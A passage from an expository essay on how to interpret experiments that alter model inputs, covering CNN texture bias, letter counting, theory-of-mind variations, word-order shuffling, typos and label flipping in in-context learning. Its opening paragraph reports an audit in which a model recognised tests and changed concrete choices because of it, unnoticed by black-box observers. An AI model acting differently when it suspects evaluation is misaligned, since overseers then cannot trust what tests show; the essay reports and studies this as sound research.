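A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic reviewed conversations from an automated audit using tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the conversations, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed. A researcher with only black-box access could miss the model's suspicion if the model did not write it down.

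The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test scenarios that the models could barely distinguish from real use. CHIVE edits real chatbot conversations, which should also make a model less likely to identify an input as a test, though the edits could still introduce something artificial.

### Do image classifiers prefer texture?

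A well-known dispute about image classifiers involves several of these confounds. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which classify a picture by combining information from small neighbouring regions. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's outline with a chair's surface. People mostly named the object that matched the shape, while the networks' labels mostly matched the texture. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks were biased towards texture.

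Later researchers found that the deeper layers of such networks contain information about shape. This showed that the networks register shape, but it did not refute the texture hypothesis, because a network may contain information that it does not use.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identified three confounds in the original experiment:

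- The supposed texture also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that chose "chair" might have recognised part of a chair's shape.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which made it a stronger signal than in an ordinary photograph.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that the experiment measured a network's preference, meaning which cue determines its answer when two cues point to different objects. They say the conclusion, however, was about reliance, meaning how much accuracy the network loses on ordinary pictures when a cue is missing.

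The two can differ. Suppose a classifier gives each possible answer points and chooses the one with the most. A boat's shape adds 3 points to "boat", and its texture adds 2, or 4 if the texture fills the whole picture. One wrong answer always gets 2.5 points.

| Picture | Points for "boat" | Best other score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boat | 5 | 2.5 | boat |
| Boat without its texture | 3 | 2.5 | boat |
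| Boat without its shape | 2 | 2.5 | wrong object |
| Boat's shape with chair texture on the boat only | 3 | 2.5 | boat |
| Boat's shape with chair texture everywhere | 3 | 4 | chair |

This classifier relies on shape, since it fails on the ordinary boat only when the shape is missing. Yet it classifies the last picture, the one most like those in the original experiment, by its texture. The result of a preference test depends on how strongly each cue appears in the test picture, and Geirhos and colleagues made the texture unusually strong.

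To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shapes with a 6 × 6 grid. They removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people also took part, this time choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

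| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |

A widely used convolutional network, ResNet50 with standard training, kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28 per cent when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. They suggest that pieces of outline in the texture may have caused the original result.

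Their conclusion depends on whether each new edit isolates its cue, which the researchers checked by measuring fine detail and edges. The smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the measured texture and 80 per cent of the measured shape. Shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left all of the measured texture but only 18 per cent of the measured shape. The comparison between 80 and 28 per cent is therefore between a moderate reduction in texture and a drastic disruption of shape. The texture measurement can also overstate how much texture survives shuffling. Shuffling moves pixels without changing them, so it hardly affects measurements of fine detail, but it can break up a coarse pattern such as a giraffe's patches.

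Shuffled pictures also look unnatural, with artificial edges where the pieces meet, and this may account for some of the lost accuracy, as with deleted words. The two versions of ResNet50 are consistent with this explanation, since they have the same architecture but kept 28 and 62 per cent of their accuracy. Burgert and colleagues attribute the higher figure to modern training, which may teach a network to use a wider range of cues. They also acknowledge that some training methods alter pictures in ways similar to their edits. The higher figure may therefore come just from training on similarly damaged pictures.

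Other results support their interpretation. The same texture filter greatly reduced the accuracy of ResNet50 networks trained to classify satellite and aerial pictures, where fields and residential areas differ mainly in texture. The filter is therefore strong enough to reveal reliance on texture in at least some networks. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once in everyday photographs, accuracy was highest when shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and very low when only colour remained.

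An exact comparison would require one edit that removes only shape and another that removes an equal amount of texture without affecting shape. None of the filters Burgert and colleagues measured could do this. A box blur, which averages neighbouring pixels, reduced texture to 19 per cent, close to the 18 per cent of shape that survived shuffling, but it also reduced shape to 36 per cent. The experiments are good evidence that these networks can recognise most everyday objects with much less fine texture, but they do not show how much more the networks depend on local shape than on texture.

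## Does failure on an altered input show that a concept is missing?

The texture dispute was about which cues a network uses. Researchers also alter inputs to argue that a model lacks a concept altogether. The argument usually runs like this:

1. A model that had the concept would still answer correctly after a trivial change to the question.
2. After such a change, the model answers wrongly.
3. The model therefore lacks the concept.

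The argument is valid, but its first premise holds only if nothing but a missing concept could cause a wrong answer to the altered question. To answer correctly, the model needs the concept, but it also has to interpret the question correctly, make any other inferences the new version requires, and give its answer in the right form. A wrong answer shows that at least one of these requirements wasn't met, but not which one.

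The psychologist Tomer Ullman defends the argument with a multiplication example in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). If a machine answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, he argues, we should not average these results and report 99 per cent success, because the one failure suggests that the machine memorised small products and never learned to multiply. That is a reasonable suspicion about a machine, but most people who know how to multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong if they had to answer immediately and without paper. They would lose track of the intermediate results.

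### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Developmental psychologists rely on this distinction because young children often fail tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, but they cannot yet say the words, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

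Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They use "task demand" to mean a challenge that a test adds but does not aim to measure. For example, putting sums into a story adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, in more and less demanding ways. In the less demanding grammar test, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding one, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and some that did well on those were close to guessing on the more demanding ones. In three of the four areas they studied,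 the gap was significantly smaller for larger models. A demanding test can therefore make a concept seem to appear at a certain model size, when the larger models are just better at taking the test.

Less demanding tests can also mislead. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. When Hu and Frank compared only these two kinds of answer, small models slightly preferred the correct one. But the same models strongly preferred other, stranger answers, so the comparison counted problems as solved that the models would have got wrong.

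How much a failure tells us depends on how often a model with the concept would fail anyway. Suppose a researcher initially gives a model a 50 per cent chance of having a concept. If models without the concept fail the altered question 80 per cent of the time and models with it fail 60 per cent of the time, a failure lowers that chance only slightly:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.43

If only 5 per cent of models with the concept failed a less demanding version, a failure would lower the chance that a model has the concept to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8), or about 0.06.

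### Counting the letters in a word

Chatbots became notorious for claiming that "strawberry" contains two r's. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show that GPT-4's tokeniser splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model therefore does not receive the letters one by one. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o miscounted the r's in 15 per cent of 7,790 words. They write that language models "do not have the concept of a letter" because the models work with tokens.

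Their next experiment complicates this conclusion. They trained GPT-4o further on examples of counting r's, which reduced its error rate for r to 0.7 per cent. The error rate for m also fell, from 11.8 to 1.6 per cent, although the examples contained no counts of m. GPT-4o probably already had information about which tokens contain an m, and the training taught it to use that information. This explanation does not account for the error rate for the letter a, which fell only from 13.0 to 12.6 per cent.

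In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked inside open models for information about the letters in a word. They gave 10,000 prompts, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion weights. The correct count was one, two or three equally often, so guessing would score 33 per cent. The models scored close to that, and versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40 per cent. Most Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. From these outputs alone, a researcher could easily conclude that the models had no information about a word's letters.

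But the researchers could read the letter counts from the models' internal activity. They trained a separate linear probe for each letter and tested it on words left out of its training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly. Accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and stayed below 80 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B, the model for which Datta and colleagues compared the two positions.

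The probes' 80 per cent is not directly comparable with the models' 33 per cent. Few words contain "q" more than once, for instance, so the probe for that letter may only have had to tell words with a "q" from words without one. Still, the probes' result is hard to explain if the models had no information about spelling.

### Is the information used?

The probes support a weaker conclusion than Datta and colleagues' claim that the models often compute the correct answer internally but fail to express it. The researchers trained one probe for each letter, so a probe for "i" could detect a fact about the spelling of "distribution" that the model encodes regardless of the question. To answer, the model also has to select the count for the right letter and carry it to the end of the prompt, which it may never do.

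The researchers' other main evidence comes from the logit lens. At each layer, they measured how far the probability of the model's eventual wrong answer exceeded that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, this gap grew in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of Qwen's usual answer, "1", by about 30 percentage points. Datta and colleagues say the components responsible suppress the correct answer.

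However, they calculated these figures only for prompts that the model got wrong. The wrong answer must finish ahead in every such run, so the gap is almost certain to grow somewhat. The gap could also be small in earlier layers because neither number has much probability yet. And if the final layer favours "1" whatever the word, this bias towards a default answer would help the model when the correct count is one, so it would not be a mechanism that specifically suppresses correct answers. Running the same analysis on correctly answered prompts would help to distinguish these possibilities.

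Activation patching can test whether the letter information affects the answer. Datta and colleagues ran pairs of prompts with different answers, such as counting the a's in "apple" and in "ada". They copied activity from the first run into the second and checked how far the model's preference moved back towards the first answer. No group of attention heads had a strong or consistent effect. Small effects, mostly below 5 per cent, appeared in many layers. One head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made the preference worse by 10 to 15 per cent, which fits suppression but is only modest evidence for it.

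So the models carry information about letters, but it is unclear whether they use it when they count. By Harding's criteria, carrying the information is not enough for a representation. The failure shows that these models cannot reliably count letters when they have to answer at once, but not that they lack information about letters.

### Letter counting in newer models

Datta and colleagues found that their larger models did no better than their smaller ones, and suggest that greater scale does not solve the problem. Results from newer models make that doubtful for character tasks in general. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. When asked for the length of a string, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights gave the exact answer in 70, 88 and 96 per cent of cases. Most models with at least 27 billion weights scored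 90 per cent or more on simple tasks such as deciding whether a word contains a given letter. These figures are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones, because counting all the characters in a string is a different task from counting one letter.

The ability still has limits. When Larni and colleagues asked models for the characters between two numbered positions in a long text, the best model was right less than 7 per cent of the time. The task requires keeping an exact count over thousands of characters, so it tests much more than whether the model knows what a character is.

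Most of the evidence on leading chatbots is anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's official account announced in April 2026 that it could finally count the r's in "strawberry", but users soon found that it failed on "cranberry". Rabe and colleagues had collected similar failures from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini in November 2025. They also found signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself. A model that has learned this one answer would pass without counting, so passing is weak evidence that it can count letters. We also can't estimate from a few screenshots how often these chatbots fail on other words. A model that first writes the word out letter by letter faces an easier task, because each letter can then be a separate token.

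### False beliefs and the transparent bag

A similar dispute concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want or know. In a standard test for children, the child knows what is really in a mislabeled container and has to predict what someone who sees only the label will believe is inside. To answer correctly, the child must keep that person's false belief separate from the facts.

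The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models tests of this kind. He had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, to keep the models from relying on memorised examples. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

Ullman had responded to an earlier version of this work, which tested GPT-3.5. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that Sam believes the bag contains "chocolate". Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, but the probability of "chocolate" was still 95 per cent. It was 98 per cent when the story said that Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when Sam had filled the bag and written the false label herself.

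The result for the transparent bag depended on the question. When the story continued with Sam's delight at finding the bag and ended "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" by 58 to 36 per cent. Ullman had originally reported a failure on this question too, but traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. A single failure therefore doesn't prove that a concept is missing, since a small formatting error can cause one.

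Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably had no theory of mind. Citing Block, he added that we can reasonably judge a mind by the process behind its behaviour, so even a model that passed every variation might lack a theory of mind. On this view, failing a variation is evidence against theory of mind, but passing is only weak evidence for it, and a strong case would require evidence about the model's internal process.

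### What GPT-4 was missing

Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested the transparent container more systematically and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both correct only 18.8 per cent of the time, whereas Kosinski had reported 90 per cent for GPT-4 on the ordinary version. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) investigated what caused this drop. They used a method called SCALPEL, in which they added one missing inference at a time to the story and checked whether the model's answers improved.

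In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with the label "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, and the correct answer is ice cream, because she can see it. The researchers collected 20 answers to each version of each story. GPT-4's results were:

| Version of the story | Correct answers |
|---|---|
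| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and "recognizes what is inside" | 90% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and "recognizes what it says" | 27% |
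| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and "visualizes what is inside" | 56% |

GPT-4 systematically followed the label in the altered task. It was not answering at random, since guessing would score 50 per cent. Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which suggests that the word's meaning was not the main obstacle. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, whether or not the container was mentioned last.

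GPT-4's score rose sharply, to 90 per cent, when the story included a sentence in which Anna recognised what was inside. That sentence also made the story longer and put more words between the label and the question. These side effects cannot explain the rise, because "recognizes what it says" has both and GPT-4 scored only 27 per cent with it. The version with "visualizes" tests whether any mention of Anna's mental state would help. It did, but much less than the sentence in which she recognised the contents.

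Neither control is fully neutral. "What it says" draws attention back to the label, which may be why GPT-4 did worse with this phrase than when Anna just looked at the container. GPT-4 did 63 percentage points better when Anna recognised the contents than with this control, but 50 points better than when she just looked. "Visualizes what is inside" also mentions the contents, and someone can visualise something that is not there. Pi and colleagues added both controls after seeing the main result, and could no longer test them on the same version of GPT-3.5, which had reached only 54 per cent even when Anna recognised the contents.

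The main remaining problem is that the phrase "recognizes what is inside" nearly gives away the answer. GPT-4 might have responded to the phrase without linking it to Anna's belief. To test this, one could use an opaque container and have Anna's brother recognise what is inside before she arrives, but not tell her. The correct answer would then be jam, and if GPT-4 chose ice cream, it would probably be responding to the phrase alone.

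If GPT-4 did use the phrase correctly, the dispute is about what the concept of belief includes. Keller and Eisenmann attribute the result to a gap in the model's knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. In their view, GPT-4 could work out what Anna wants from what she knows, but did not infer what she knows from what she can see. Pi and colleagues reply, in effect, that this inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but lacks the robust understanding that people have.

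However, they also note that people did relatively poorly on the transparent version in another study. If failing that version proved that someone lacked the concept of belief, many of those people would lack it too. A better comparison would give people and models the same stories with the same added sentences.

### Altered stories and newer models

Newer models handle many of these changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's variations. Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 reasoned before answering and passed both stories in which a transparent container had a misleading label. Without reasoning, Claude got half marks. Ullman's result for the transparent bag therefore does not apply to these models, although two stories are too few to establish how reliable the models are.

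Almost every model still failed when an object moved from one visible place to another. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers expected Adu to notice the flower on the suitcase, and they suspect that models fail because they cannot picture the scene. Judging by its comment, Claude may also have followed the familiar version of the test, much as GPT-4o mini may have done with the trolley problem. A person could also walk straight to the chest before looking around, so Claude's answer is not clearly wrong. Using SCALPEL's method, a researcher could add to the story that Adu sees the flower on entering the room.

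Tests that require action add further demands. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model that correctly states what someone believes may not act accordingly. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) asked models to bring about particular beliefs in others through planning and action, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones. People also found false beliefs significantly harder, so greater difficulty is not by itself a sign that the concept is missing.

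### How open models keep track of beliefs

Some researchers have looked inside open models for the process that Ullman thought behaviour could not reveal. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B in which probes could separately read what a character believed and what was true. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how such information leads to an answer. They studied Llama-3-70B in most detail, and also a larger Llama model and Qwen2.5-14B.

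In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. The researchers propose that the model answers a question about Carla and the cup in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
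2. At the token for each drink, it stores the marks of the matching character and container.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the matching drink, and retrieves that drink's mark, "second".
4. It uses this mark to look back at the story again and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. To test them, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the model's activity at the last token of this story's prompt into its run on the original story. When they copied activity from after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as we would expect if the model had already retrieved the word. When they copied activity from layers 34 to 52, the answer consistently changed to "beer".

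"Beer" is the wrong answer to both versions of the question, but it is the first drink in the original story, and Carla's drink comes first in the second story. The copied activity therefore seems to have carried the instruction to retrieve the first drink, not the name of a drink. This result would be hard to explain if the model only associated certain words with certain answers.

The researchers also added sentences stating whether one character could see what the other did. They then copied the model's activity from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not, and the model's answer about Bob's belief changed from "unknown" to the drink. The model thus uses information about who can see whom to determine what each character knows.

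This is strong evidence that these models answer such questions by a systematic process, but it does not settle the dispute over GPT-4. Prakash and colleagues studied different models, and each of their main experiments used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly. The containers in these stories were opaque, and the text stated who could see what. GPT-4's difficulty seemed to be inferring this from a description of the container.

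Each character in these stories either knows what a container holds or doesn't, and none has a false belief about it. A model could use the same process to track who owns what, so the lookbacks may not be specific to beliefs. The paper reports that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, a more varied set of stories about what people perceive and believe.

A more decisive experiment would use an open model that fails the transparent-container task but succeeds when the story says that Anna recognises the contents. Researchers could copy the model's internal activity at that sentence into a run where Anna only looks at the container. If the model then answered "ice cream" and still kept Anna's belief separate from her brother's, it probably failed the original task because it did not infer from Anna's looking that she knew the contents. If the copied activity produced "ice cream" whichever character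 had recognised the contents, the model would be following a cue in the text instead of tracking each character's beliefs.

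## If an edit changes nothing, does the model ignore what was edited?

A model can use a piece of information and still give the same output without it. The OR spam filter, for example, responds to "prize", yet deleting "prize" has no effect while "urgent" is still there. An unchanged output therefore doesn't establish that a model ignores what was edited, such as word order, although researchers often conclude this.

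Suppose a researcher edits negative film reviews and the ratings stay negative. There are at least five possible explanations, and each suggests a different follow-up experiment:

| Explanation | Example | Follow-up experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not use the information | A new name for the director has no effect | Try famous and unknown names in many kinds of review |
| The input contains the information twice | "An awful, dreadful film" loses "awful" | Delete "dreadful" as well |
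| The model repairs the damage | "The film was awfl" | Damage the word until nobody could recognise it |
| The task does not need the information | "Film awful was the" | Use reviews in which word order decides the meaning |
| The internal change does not reach the measured output | The probability of "negative" falls from 0.99 to 0.80 | Record probabilities instead of ratings |

A small sample can also hide a real effect, so the researcher should first check how large an effect the data rule out.

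### Models trained on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia with the words in every sentence shuffled. They then trained the models further on tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, using normal sentences. On average, the models scored only 3.3 percentage points lower than a model trained on normal text throughout.

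This experiment shows that a model can do well on these tasks even when the text in its first and longest stage of training lacks natural word order. Because the experiment changed the training text rather than the queries, it doesn't establish whether a normally trained model uses word order when it processes a sentence.

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The tasks might not need word order, or the models might learn it from the normal sentences in the second stage. When they shuffled the words in the second stage too, accuracy fell only slightly on two tasks but noticeably on the others, so each explanation seems right for some tasks.

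Training on shuffled sentences also caused a real loss that the benchmark did not reveal. Before any second-stage training, the researchers asked the models to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences where another noun came between the subject and the verb. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The normal model was right 91 per cent of the time, and the model trained on shuffled sentences was right 59 per cent of the time.

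Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) examined the same models in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They gave a probe a model's internal activity for two words from a normal sentence and trained it to tell which word came first. The probe was right 72 per cent of the time for the model trained on shuffled sentences, 80 per cent for the normal model, and 50 per cent for a model given no position information. The first two models receive a position code with every token, so the probe may partly have read codes that survived to the last layer. Its success on the shuffled model therefore does not show that that model had learned anything about English word order.

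However, the position codes themselves had a structure that completely random text would not have produced. Ravishankar and colleagues traced this to order that the shuffling had left behind:

- Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before the tokeniser split them, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in order.
- In short sentences, some words ended up next to their original neighbours by chance.
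- Some words are more common in short sentences, so they give a clue to how far away the end of the sentence is.

Ravishankar and colleagues also tried eight harder tasks. The shuffled model scored less than two points below the normal one on two of them, but about eight points below it on average on the other six. One of the six uses sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Working out who "he" is requires knowing who explained the theory to whom. Second-stage training on normal sentences did not make up for the loss.

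### Shuffling the words in a query

Other researchers shuffled the test sentences instead of the training text, and Ravishankar and colleagues recount that this also had little effect on many tasks in the benchmark that Sinha and colleagues used. Here too, if the words alone are enough to solve a task, an unchanged answer to a shuffled query is no evidence that the model cannot use word order. As in the training experiments, some order also survives the shuffling, because moving whole words keeps the letters of each word in place and can leave some neighbours together.

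A researcher can avoid both problems with two reviews that contain the same words, such as "The film was good, not bad" and "The film was bad, not good". A model that ignored word order would rate them the same. If the model being tested consistently rates them differently, it uses word order for at least this pair, even if shuffling the words in other reviews barely changes their ratings.

### Do models repair typos?

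Typos often leave a model's answer unchanged. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted random characters into the most important words, as in "a youneg s5wan". With one typo, Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters still answered correctly 86, 93 and 95 per cent of the time.

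To find out how the models do this, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to typos. A typo also changes how a word is split into tokens. To control for this, they compared "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you" and "neg", with the correct spelling split into "y" and "oung". They defined typo neurons as the 0.5 per cent whose activity was highest for typos relative to both the normal text and this control. This definition always selects some neurons, but a few stood out clearly from the rest.

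The researchers then switched off the typo neurons by setting their output to zero:

| Model | Typos, all neurons on | Typos, typo neurons off | No typos, all neurons on | No typos, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86% | 73% | 100% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | 91% | 100% | 96% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most three points, so the typo neurons do matter. But in every model, switching off the typo neurons reduced accuracy at least as much on correctly spelled text as on text with typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that these neurons probably also process grammar or word structure. The experiment shows that the models register typos internally, but it does not isolate a repair mechanism.

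Someone with only black-box access could test for repair by deleting the damaged word. If the model still answers "cygnet" when the definition is just "a swan", "youneg" may not have been necessary for that answer. If the model answers "cygnet" for "a youneg swan" but not for "a swan", it must have recovered something from the misspelling.

### How much information does scrambling destroy?

Many people can read text in which the inner letters of each word are scrambled, an effect known as typoglycemia. A model that can also read such text does not necessarily ignore letter order. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) asked how much information the scrambling removes.

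The researchers took about 1.1 million distinct words from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and put the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order. Two words become indistinguishable if they share their first letter, last letter and inner letters, as "form" and "from" do. This happened to only 1,372 words, or about 0.12 per cent. When they sorted all the letters of each word, the figure rose to 1.27 per cent.

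These percentages count each distinct word once, so they understate how often a reader would meet an ambiguous word. The 1,372 words occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. By the same calculation, sorting all the letters makes more than a third of the words in running text ambiguous.

Context is usually enough to identify the intended word. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous words and had BERT choose between the candidates, such as "form" and "from" in "I am originally ___ New York". BERT chose correctly 97 per cent of the time, whether the researchers had sorted only the inner letters or all of them. This result probably overstates how much context helps a model with scrambled text, because the rest of each sentence was intact. A model that always chose the more common word would also do well on pairs like "from"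 and "form".

Since scrambling the inner letters removes so little information, an unchanged answer cannot show that a model ignores their order. A better test would use two words that differ only in that order and both fit the context. For example, a researcher could ask the model which sentence is about a court case, "The trial was long and tiring" or "The trail was long and tiring." A model that ignored the order of the inner letters could not tell the two sentences apart.

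### Random labels in example prompts

A prompt can contain worked examples, such as several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels have to be correct. They gave six language models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Average performance fell by only 0 to 5 points.

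Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not rely on how texts were paired with labels in the examples. They argued that examples help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. As evidence, they found that replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly.

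But random labels are a poor test of whether a model uses the pairing. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are still correct, so the right and wrong examples tend to cancel out. Imagine a learner that starts with odds of 100 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse. Each correct label multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each wrong one divides them by 1.5. After 16 examples:

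- If eight labels are wrong, the odds are still 100 to 1.
- If all 16 are wrong, the odds are 100/1.5¹⁶, or about 0.15 to 1, so the learner reverses its answers.

With random labels, this learner would reverse its answers only if at least 14 of the 16 labels were wrong, which happens in about one prompt in 500. It uses every label, but an experiment with random labels would make it look as though it ignores them.

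### Flipped labels

The stronger test is to make every label wrong. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gradually increased the share of wrong labels in two-label tasks. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent when all were wrong. Since guessing would score 50 per cent, the model must have followed the reversed labels in most cases. The accuracy of smaller models changed much less and often stayed above 50 per cent.

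Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn only from the examples which label went with which kind of text. Large models lost little accuracy, and small models lost much more. The large models could therefore learn the pairing when the task required it.

A model can respond to flipped labels without adopting the reversed rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples before each question. On one set of film reviews, its accuracy was 92.5 per cent with correct labels and 47.4 per cent with flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot override the usual meaning of labels in models of this size. That may be right, but the flipped labels still had a large effect, since they reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing.

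Similarly, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes two small models of other designs that hardly benefited from correct labels but did much worse when every label was wrong.

Averages can hide effects too. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reexamined the original result on 17 datasets. For the open model GPT-J, the difference between all-correct and all-wrong labels reached 80 points on a hate-speech task, while other tasks showed almost no difference. Those other tasks were mostly ones on which the models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

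Further training can also weaken a model's response. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM, a Google model, fell to as low as 31 per cent accuracy with flipped labels, but versions trained to follow instructions never fell below the level of guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels partly restored their ability to follow flipped labels. None of this training used flipped labels. A lack of response in an instruction-trained model may therefore reflect a preference for the usual meanings rather than an inability to learn new ones.

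### Where labels take effect inside a model

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens to track how false labels affect a model's answer. In GPT-J, accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the prompt's labels were correct or false. From about the 14th layer, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with false ones. Someone who looked only at the early layers would have concluded that the labels made no difference.

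With 40 examples, random labels lowered GPT-J's final accuracy by 15 points, and consistently false labels lowered it by 28. Removing the contribution of the layers after the 16th raised accuracy with false labels from 37 to 48 per cent and hardly changed accuracy with correct labels. Some attention heads copy labels from similar earlier examples, and removing five of them reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false labels by 39 per cent on average. These results are causal evidence that GPT-J uses the pairing of texts and labels.

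Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that some attention heads make the model favour the set of possible labels, while others help it choose the right label from that set. Random labels still show the model which answers are possible, so the first group of heads can work normally. This may help explain why random labels often do so little harm.

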